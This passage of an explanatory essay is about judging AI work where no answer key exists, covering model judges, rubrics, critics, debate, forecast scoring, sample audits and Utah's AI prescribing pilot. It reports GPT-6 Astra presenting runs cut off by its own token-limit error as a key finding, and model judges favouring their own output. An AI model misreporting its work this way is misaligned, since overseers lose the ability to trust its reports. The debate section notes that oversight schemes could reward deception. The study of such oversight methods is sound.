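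For a new glue or alloy, the score has to come from a measurement. In an automated laboratory, a model proposes a recipe, robots mix it, an instrument measures the result, and the model uses the reading to choose the next recipe. This is a full feedback loop with a sensor that is independent of the model, so if the model is wrong about the chemistry, the glue will fail regardless of the model's confidence.

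The readings need interpretation, however. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 equally strong glue recipes, and random measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5%. The highest reading will be about 12.5% above the true strength on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. A system that reports this reading as the recipe's strength will claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Measuring the recipe several more times will reveal the mistake, so a careful laboratory reserves some of its capacity for repeats. Strength measurements also won't show that a glue is poisonous.

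Simulations are faster and cheaper than experiments, but they calculate a result instead of measuring it. In a text adventure this makes no difference, because the simulated rules are the only reality. A simulation of a chemical reaction uses equations that somebody chose, and if these leave out a side reaction, an AI model can find a recipe that works only in the simulation. The heater that calculated the room's temperature from its own setting had the same weakness. A laboratory can use simulation to narrow a thousand recipes to ten, then test those ten by experiment.

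The time an experiment takes also limits which questions an automated laboratory can answer. It can measure a glue's strength in a day, but learning how a diet affects people takes years, and automation can't shorten that.

### Law, policy and advice

In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that machine checking will spread from proofs and code to the rest of knowledge work. Documents would come with a checklist showing that several language models had found the claims accurate, the reasoning consistent, the central idea novel and the writing readable. This may well be useful, but Lean's kernel applies fixed rules, whereas a tick from a language model is another model's opinion, subject to the errors that models share.

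Parts of legal work have fixed rules. Suppose an appeal is due within 30 days of a judgment, and the judgment is dated 3 March. A program can confirm that the deadline is 2 April. But if the law counts from the day the client received the judgment, and that was 10 March, the deadline is 9 April. The program's arithmetic is right in both cases, and the hard part is working out from the law which date to enter. Similar programs could check tax thresholds, eligibility for a benefit, or whether two clauses of a contract can both apply.

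Other legal terms are hard to handle this way. *What Info Is Verifiable?* uses a distinction from economics between facts that a court can establish, such as whether it rained, and facts that it can't, such as whether someone felt discouraged. People can insure themselves against rain but not against discouragement, because a contract needs a condition that a court can check. A rule that requires "reasonable notice" falls between the two. A programmer could define it as 14 days so that a program could check every notice, but the term is deliberately vague so that judges can consider the circumstances.

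*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that people use "hard to verify" for several different problems. Checking whether 40 cited cases support a memo takes a lot of reading, but a patient reader can do it, and having machines do the reading would help. Whether a client should accept a settlement depends on how much the client fears a trial, and more reading won't resolve that. A simulation can estimate the effects of a policy to cut traffic, but whether quieter streets are worth longer journeys is for residents to decide.

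A formal check would be easy to run on a text like the footbridge notice. A program can search for the words "no more than ten people" and reject any notice without them. But before writing that program, somebody has to read the inspector's record and realise that walkers need to know the limit, and by then they have already found the omission the program was meant to catch. The specification is worth writing if the council needs the same notice in twenty versions, or for forty bridges with similar records, because one specification can check them all. For a single memo about one client, writing the specification may take as long as writing the memo.

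## Judging quality where no answer key exists

No lookup or calculation can test whether a legal memo gives good advice, so a person or another model has to read the memo and judge qualities such as whether the advice suits the client. The verdict is an opinion and can be wrong, just as the memo can.

### Scores and comparisons

The simplest model judge receives a question, an answer and an instruction such as "Rate this answer from 1 to 10". The scale has no fixed meaning, so one judge may give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5. Many researchers instead show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Over many questions, these choices produce a ranking of the systems that wrote the answers.

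Comparing two answers doesn't show whether either is good enough. If two notices for a footbridge both leave out its ten-person limit, the judge will pick the better-written one, and the council will publish a dangerous notice.

The order of the answers can also affect the judge's choice. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 30 of 100 pairs and splits the other 70 evenly. The system that always comes first then wins 65 to 35. In 2023, when model judges were new, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders for only 65% of pairs. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, but this doubles the number of judgments.

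Zheng and colleagues also padded answers by repeating their points in other words. GPT-3.5 judged the padded version better 91% of the time and GPT-4 only 9%, so this crude form of length bias shrank quickly as models improved. Length is harder to correct for than order, because the longer answer may include something useful that the shorter one omits.

Models can also favour their own work. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, compared feedback on programming students' answers from OpenAI's o1 and from nine teaching assistants. Three researchers and o1 then rated the feedback. The researchers rated o1's feedback higher on average than the assistants', and o1 rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did. A lenient judge that added half a mark to everyone's work would do the same, so a test for self-preference has to check whether the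 judge inflates scores for its own work more than for other people's.

Leniency matters most when someone wants to know whether work is acceptable. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated adverts, and people decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these people with a model judge that opens the files and inspects them. The researchers set its threshold using four older AI systems, so that it accepted about 3% of their work, as people had. They then applied it to two newer models:

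| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed, even assuming it passed every project people accepted. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90). A judge like this can help a company choose between two models, but it isn't reliable enough for a client to use when deciding whether to pay for a particular floor plan.

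One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the judge was too generous. GPT-5.5 delivered a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface detail. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around to notice this, which AI agents are still weak at.

Written research is also hard to judge from the finished product alone. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study. Running the code and data exposed flaws, including errors in the code, that reviews based on the text alone had missed.

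### Breaking quality into criteria

A rubric replaces the question "How good is this?" with a list of narrower ones. Each criterion has a weight, and the judge decides whether the text meets it. If the weights wᵢ add up to 100, and xᵢ is 1 for a criterion that the text meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, the score is

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

This example applies a rubric for the footbridge notice to two drafts. Draft A reads, "The footbridge is open. It passed a load test last month. Please take care when crossing." Draft B reads, "The footbridge opened in 1947. Walkers may cross it today. No more than ten people may cross at a time."

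| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that no more than ten people may cross at a time | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| States that walkers may cross now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Contains no claim that conflicts with the inspector's record | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Uses words that any walker will understand | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Has three sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 80 |

With equal weights, both drafts would score 80, although one has a harmless wrong date and the other could put thirty people on the bridge. If the limit had a weight of 20 and agreement with the record had 40, the dangerous draft would score higher. Choosing the weights is therefore also a judgement, and somebody has to make it before the model judge scores the drafts.

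Even with sensible weights, a total score can hide a serious fault. A council that publishes anything scoring above 50 would publish draft A. One remedy is to make some criteria compulsory. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, on which a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure.

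Compulsory criteria require a very accurate judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that three fast language models matched human verdicts on yes-or-no criteria only 70% to 80% of the time. If a judge is right 80% of the time on each criterion and its mistakes are independent, a notice that meets all five criteria would pass only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 35 criteria, it would pass about once in 2,500 attempts. Judging errors matter less with a weighted total because one wrong verdict changes it only a little.

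Writing a rubric also takes expertise. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, practising professionals described their most common tasks, then wrote the prompts and rubrics. The medical experts were 18 physicians with an average of 8.8 years in primary care. Someone with that experience probably knows what a good answer must include, but a rubric can still detect only the omissions its author thought of, and it can penalise a good answer that takes an unexpected approach.

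### Two kinds of judge, the same mistakes

If the first judge might be wrong, a second judge can apply the same rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much this helps in experiments that began in September 2026. They used a language model, which reasons before it gives a verdict and can explain it, and a "decision model", which returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Because the designs are so different, one might expect them to fail on different items.

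Rao and Callison-Burch gave the same 5,003 items to two decision models, Jev and the Decider, and three language models. Each item paired a text with one criterion, and the texts included chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies and essays by people learning English. On the items where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors.

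A cascade lets a cheap judge decide the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. This can save a lot of money, since the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models. But a cascade can't fix the first judge's confident errors, and the stronger judge often makes the same errors anyway. Even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight, no cascade was more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge.

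Some of these shared "errors" may come from the human labels. On six of the seven sets that used graded levels, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters did. The raters had each benchmark's original instructions, whereas the judges read criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote. If the raters followed an unwritten custom of marking leniently, every judge would look too harsh in the same way. That would still be a problem for anyone trying to reproduce human marks, but it wouldn't mean that the judges had missed the same flaws.

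### Critique

A rubric lists possible faults in advance, whereas a critic reads the finished text, lists the flaws it finds and leaves the judge to weigh them. This can help because it is often easier to confirm a flaw someone else has pointed out than to find it. A council officer might read the footbridge notice several times without realising that something is missing. If a critic writes that the inspector's record limits the bridge to ten people and the notice doesn't mention this, the officer can quickly confirm both points.

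In 2024, OpenAI ran an early large test with CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. For naturally occurring errors in that code, human reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and found about as many real bugs.

The main drawback of using a critic is that it invents flaws, because a model asked to find faults will usually report some. Chen and colleagues describe several such cases from education. Balse and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 explain the faults in 30 incorrect student programs. It identified at least one real fault in 28 of them, but half of its explanations contained a false statement. Estévez-Ayres and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on 52 programs, 35 of which had none of the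 three faults under study. The models often caught nearly every real fault, but for each kind of fault, at most 44% of their reports were correct. Newer critics are probably more accurate, but a larger share of their reports will still be false when real faults are rare.

Scoring a critic against a human's comments can make it look worse than it is. Dai and colleagues (2024; also described by Chen and colleagues) had GPT-4 comment on 103 student project proposals. It often commented on aspects that the instructor hadn't mentioned, and a human assessor approved 90.1% of these extra comments. Treating the instructor's comments as complete would have meant counting the extra ones as false alarms.

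A critic's approval is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety pairs each working agent with an independent critic that reviews the files as a demanding client would. The worker revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The researchers found that this improved the work, but people still accepted only 15.8% of the projects from the best model, Claude Fable 5.

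### Debate

In a debate, the critic has an opponent. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It usually works like this:

1. Two models receive a question, and each defends a different answer.
2. They take turns to argue, and each can attack the other's claims and quote evidence.
3. A judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and picks an answer.

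Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose a memo's conclusion depends on ten claims, each claim depends on ten smaller ones, and each of those depends on ten passages in court decisions. Someone checking the whole memo would have to read 1,000 passages. In a debate, the opponent names the claim it disputes, then the smaller claim beneath it, then the passage that doesn't support it, so the judge reads only that passage. This works only if the opponent can find the bad passage and the judge can recognise the fault when shown it.

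Experiments in 2024 gave some support to the idea that debate helps a judge. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help, and human judges answered 88%, compared with 60%. The debaters could quote from the story, however, so part of the gain came from giving the judge new information. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help more than letting the judge answer directly.

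Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that the benefit may shrink as questions get harder. Experts often recognise a bad argument from experience but struggle to explain why it is bad. A debater in that position may lose to an opponent who clearly explains a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues distinguish two ways accuracy could then fall. The judge might make more random mistakes, or false arguments might win so often that both debaters have a reason to use them. The second would be much worse, because debate would then reward deception.

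A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose the footbridge notice omits the limit of ten people, but a critic objects that it doesn't mention dogs, and the officer rejects the notice for that reason. A test that counts only verdicts would record a success, because the notice deserved rejection. But the model will add a sentence about dogs and still leave out the limit.

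Most earlier experiments scored only the verdict, so Recchia and colleagues built a test that also scores the reason for it. The test contains long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where it went wrong. A model must decide whether each solution is flawed and, if it is, name the same flaw as the expert. In one part of the programming set, every argument reaches the right verdict on a program but misdescribes the program's flaw.

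The researchers tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and found that their ability varied by subject. They suggest that future debates could use a model that does badly in a subject as the weak judge and a better one as the debater. A Claude model decided whether each answer named the expert's flaw, so this test of judges itself depends partly on a model judge.

Debate also needs opponents who disagree. If both models have learned the same false date, neither will challenge it. And many open-ended questions don't have two rival answers. A debater can quote passages from a strategy paper to show that it contradicts itself, but it's hard to prove that way that the paper is dull and misses the point.

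### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, graded AI work by hand instead of using model judges. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks based on Epoch's own work, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

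In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used the criteria that they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, which the researchers count as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work they produced if a person had submitted it. The remaining 35% may also be the hardest part. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

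While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge who read only the finished report could easily have missed the mistake, and might have found the conclusion clear and even interesting, unless they opened the results and saw that the runs had been cut off.

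Although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, its worst fault in a design task was making a graph so full of information that readers would struggle to find the point. A graph can have this fault even if every number on it is correct. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clean chart.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But in analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so self-preference persists in the strongest models.

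The 17-point gap is surprising because the two leading models are about equal on Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that they also tied at 62 on the index of another tester, Artificial Analysis, when both ran at comparable settings. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK.

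The choice of tasks may explain part of this. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* excludes open-ended tasks with unlimited valid outputs from its benchmark because nobody could check them objectively. Hong and colleagues found in October that models were better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. A benchmark that keeps only checkable tasks will therefore leave out much of what Epoch's graders marked down.

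Epoch's results also have limits. The October round had only 11 tasks, so if they counted equally, raising one task's score from 40% to 95% on a second attempt would have lifted a model's average by 5 points. The results also reflect a single employer's standard. Another organisation might have accepted the crowded graph, and it wouldn't necessarily have been wrong.

### When experts disagree

Human verdicts are the reference for nearly every test of a model judge, but experts often disagree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often one human rater matched the rounded average of the others, and how often each judge matched the average of all the raters. Here are the results for four of their sets:

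| Texts | One rater | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 51.4% | 14.1–29.8% |
| Whole conversations with chatbots | 64.9% | 46.7–56.9% |
| Chatbot replies based on a described personality | 72.6% | 57.8–60.6% |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 55.4% | 65.0–71.6% |

The rate at which people agree with each other is a useful rough ceiling for a judge. If people match each other's marks about half the time on a set, a judge can't be expected to match 95% of them. OpenAI uses a similar comparison for GDPval, its collection of professional tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety, the GDPval automated grader's agreement rate with experts is about 5 percentage points lower than the experts' agreement rate with each other.

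A judge can exceed this ceiling, though, because averaging several people's opinions reduces random error. Suppose three experts each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, independently. Any two of them agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a perfect judge would match one expert 80% of the time and the majority of the three 89.6% of the time. A judge that matches the majority 70% of the time would therefore exceed the 68% agreement between experts. But if its mistakes were independent of theirs, it would be right only about 75% of the time, less often than any one expert.

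All three language models exceeded the human figure on the long answers in the table, but a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer would have matched 68.1% of the marks. None of the judges was significantly more accurate than that rule, so their high scores are weak evidence that they can recognise a good answer.

Rounding can also make a reasonable verdict count as an error. When the raters' average fell halfway between two levels, as it did for 46.8% of the marks on the learners' essays, Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up. A judge that chose the lower level was counted as wrong, even though that level was just as close to the average.

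Disagreement among experts can come from a mistake or from a difference of judgement, and the two call for different responses. Suppose two lawyers disagree about a memo because one of them doesn't know that a statute the memo relies on has been repealed. She will change her mind once she sees the repeal, so the other lawyer has found an error in the memo. But suppose they both know the law, and one would settle the case while the other would go to trial. If they still disagree after reading each other's reasons, neither choice is an error under any standard they share. The client has to decide, and the memo should set out both options accurately.

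Averages treat these cases alike. If six of ten experts prefer one of two sound recommendations, a judge that always picks the majority view will match a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, and more skill cannot raise that figure. Counting the other 40% as errors would make a good judge look bad and encourage the developers of the memo-writing system to avoid a recommendation that four in ten experts support.

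Test designers often remove items that experts dispute. Recchia and colleagues used only the items their experts had marked as unambiguous and ready to use, which left 222 of 319 in their medical set. This makes the remaining answers trustworthy, but a judge's score on them doesn't show how it would handle cases that doctors find unclear. Rao and Callison-Burch kept disputed items and reported unanimous and split verdicts separately.

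A council or law firm can do something similar with its own work. Two reviewers mark a draft separately, giving a reason for each objection, then exchange reasons and mark it again. If both now accept an objection, such as the missing limit on the footbridge notice, the author has to fix the error. The reviewers may still disagree about whether the notice should open with the limit or with the news that the bridge is open. The author can choose either order, since a walker who reads all three sentences will learn both facts.

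## Feedback that comes late or only for a sample

Expert reviewers can grade a legal memo on the day a model writes it, but their grade is an opinion. A court ruling would be better evidence of whether the advice was sound, but it may take two years. Other feedback arrives quickly but covers only a few outputs, because nobody has time to check the rest or only some readers complain.

### What delay does to a loop

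Suppose the heated room has a controller that adds each correction to its previous setting instead of calculating a new setting from scratch. Let eₜ be the number of degrees by which the room is too cold in hour t. Every hour, the controller makes a correction of K times the error it measured k hours earlier:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − K·eₜ₋ₖ

With no delay (k = 0), each step multiplies the error by 1 − K. The error therefore shrinks for any K between 0 and 2, and a K of 1 removes it in one step.

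Suppose a draught makes the room 5 degrees too cold and each reading arrives an hour late. With K still at 1, the hourly errors are 5, 5, 0, −5, −5 and 0, and this cycle repeats forever because the controller keeps responding to errors it has already corrected. With K at 0.25, the errors start at 5, 5, 3.75, 2.5 and 1.56, and by the eighth hour the room is within a third of a degree of its target.

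In general, this loop is stable only if K is below 2 sin(π/(4k + 2)):

| Delay in steps (k) | K must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Late feedback therefore permits only cautious corrections. Suppose a company learns that its model's memos contain two warnings too many on average. Every month, it changes the model's instructions to remove the whole excess that clients reported two months earlier. With K = 1 and a delay of two steps, the loop is unstable. After five months the memos have four warnings too few, and after ten months, eight too many. The company would do better to correct a quarter of the excess each month, or to correct all of it once and then wait three months for reports on the new memos.

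In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate, so experience improves judgement. In a wicked one, feedback is late, missing or misleading, and experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate. One of his examples is a hospital doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He got plenty of feedback confirming his predictions, but he was infecting the patients himself, because he felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

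### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are a clear example of late feedback. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but the event later happens or doesn't, regardless of what anyone thinks of the forecaster's reasoning.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use to grade language models. If pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and Yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

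Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q. The second term remains even for a perfect forecaster. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, so a bad score on one question doesn't show that the forecast was an error.

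It takes many outcomes to separate skill from luck. Suppose each event in a series has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 60%. The first scores better by 0.04 on average, but it takes about 64 outcomes for this gap to reach twice its standard error, which is more than five years if one forecast resolves each month.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites 2024 benchmark scores of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading language models. Models have improved since, and Yuan and colleagues say that systems that search for evidence are competitive with expert forecasters.

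### Checking consistency before the outcome

Some errors in forecasts show up before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a client will win a case and, asked separately, a 50% chance that the client will not. Someone who accepted both probabilities would consider 60p a fair price for a ticket worth £1 if the client wins, and 50p a fair price for a ticket worth £1 if the client doesn't. Buying both tickets would cost them £1.10 and return exactly £1. They would lose 10p whatever the court decides, so at least one of the model's probabilities must be wrong.

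In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this guaranteed loss to measure how inconsistent forecasts are under ten logical rules. Under one rule, the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, must equal the chance of both. If an appeal has a 50% chance of going ahead and would then have a 40% chance of success, the chance of a successful appeal must be 20%.

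OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, often gave inconsistent probabilities for a question from a forecasting website and its opposite. In 58% of such pairs, its answers were at least as inconsistent as the 60% and 50% example. GPT-5.1 with web search still had this problem in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Its mean squared error on such pairs was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were highly consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event. Models may do better when they see the related outcomes together.

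Paleka and colleagues also tested whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate. For the rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. These figures may help someone choose a forecaster, but they don't show which of its forecasts are wrong because they compare whole forecasters.

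A consistent forecast can still be badly wrong. A model that gives a client a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of not winning passes the check even if the case is hopeless. A model that answers 50% to everything also passes several of the checks. But a consistency check might catch the bias towards "yes" that Spiro found in three models whose errors were highly correlated. If a model overestimates the probabilities of an event and its opposite by 10 points each, the two forecasts will add up to 120%.

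Removing an inconsistency doesn't necessarily remove the error. Suppose a model gives 90% for an event and 30% for its opposite. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent is to lower both by 10 points, to 80% and 20%. If the event happens, the squared error of the forecast for it rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts related forecasts until no bettor could be guaranteed a profit from them. The system became more consistent on the rules it used, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

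Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This cut the measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. An inconsistency is therefore a good reason to recheck the evidence, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which forecast to change.

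### Rewarding reviewers without an answer key

Some questions, such as whether a memo was clearly argued, will never have an outcome to check answers against. An organisation can still ask several reviewers, but it needs a way to reward careful reading when it can't tell who was right. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards each reviewer based on how their answers relate to other reviewers' answers.

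Paying reviewers only for agreeing with each other does not work. If nine memos in ten are sound, a reviewer who answers "sound" every time without reading will almost always agree with an honest colleague, and two reviewers who both do this will always agree. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a method that removes the reward for answering this way. In a simple version, two reviewers read the same memo, and each also reads a second memo that the other doesn't see. A reviewer gains a point if their verdicts on the shared memo match, and loses a point if their verdicts on the two separate memos match.

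Two reviewers who always answer "sound" gain a point for agreeing on the shared memo and lose a point for agreeing on the separate memos, so they score 0. Suppose half of the memos are flawed and two honest reviewers are each independently right 80% of the time. They agree on the shared memo 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and on the separate memos 50% of the time, so they score 0.18 on average.

The method assumes that the reviewers judge independently and that only the memo's quality links their verdicts. If half of the memos are longer than ten pages, the reviewers could agree to call every long memo flawed. Their verdicts would then always match on the shared memo and match half the time on the separate memos, giving an average score of 0.5, much more than honest reviewers get. Two language models with the same blind spot can get a similar advantage without coordinating, because their shared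 mistakes also count as matches.

### Auditing a random sample

Another option is to check a random sample of outputs thoroughly. If a share p of all outputs are wrong, the chance that n random outputs contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who finds no error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 outputs and 0.6% for 500. If the auditor finds one error in 500 outputs, the limit rises to about 0.95%.

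These limits hold only if the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only half of the errors can claim a limit no lower than 6% after 100 apparently clean cases. The cases must also be a random sample of the outputs that the claim is about. If a company replaced its model in January, an audit of last year's memos provides little evidence about the new model.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

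Utah is using staged audits to test an AI system that prescribes medicine. In October 2026, an app from the company Nolla Health began prescribing creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. It takes images of a patient's face, asks about their medical history and picks one of eight medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Human review becomes lighter in three stages:

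1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the app sends the prescriptions itself and physicians review them all afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check a sample of at least 10%.

HealthDay describes the final check as monthly, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes it as weekly.

If physicians find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3% after the first stage and below 0.6% after the second, as long as the app and its patients don't change much. But Nolla can advance without a perfect record. Its prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

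The app must also catch every "hard stop", a patient who should not have the drug and needs to go to a physician. This rule is sensible, but it may rest on very few cases. If only 5 of the first 100 patients need a hard stop and the app catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. Even if it caught 25 out of 25, it could be missing up to 11%. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. Those could include many more hard stops, but test cases may differ from the patients who sign up.

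In the final stage, a 10% sample will probably catch a large fault but may miss a rare one. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 of them are wrong. The sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. If a faulty update raises the number to 50, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. But with monthly checks, a patient may have used the wrong cream for weeks by then. About 45 of the 50 wrong prescriptions will also be outside the sample, so somebody would have to go back and find them.

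Physicians can also miss an error that doesn't show in the patient's records. Pregnancy rules out treatment through the app, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, a physician who reads the same answers as the AI may approve its prescription. Information about what happens after treatment is therefore also useful. Patients have weekly check-ins, and Nolla must report harmful effects to the state within 24 hours.

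An agreement rate also counts a disagreement over two similar creams the same as a dangerous mistake. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions and rated each disagreement between the AI and a clinician by its medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months in, none of the reported disagreements were rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Clinicians were still approving every request at that point. Outside testers had also found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, which a random sample of ordinary patients would be unlikely to reveal.

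### Corrections from users

Users see every output that a system sends them, including the ones that no auditor samples. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much their corrections help. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each. The errors were of four kinds: swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a logical condition. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback from a user:

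| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The weaker model improved more, and both improved even when told only that something was wrong. Since every answer contained an error, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would spoil a good answer because a user wrongly objected to it.

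The researchers also used feedback from 1,000 real conversations, which raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable, because a model judged whether each problem was fixed and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

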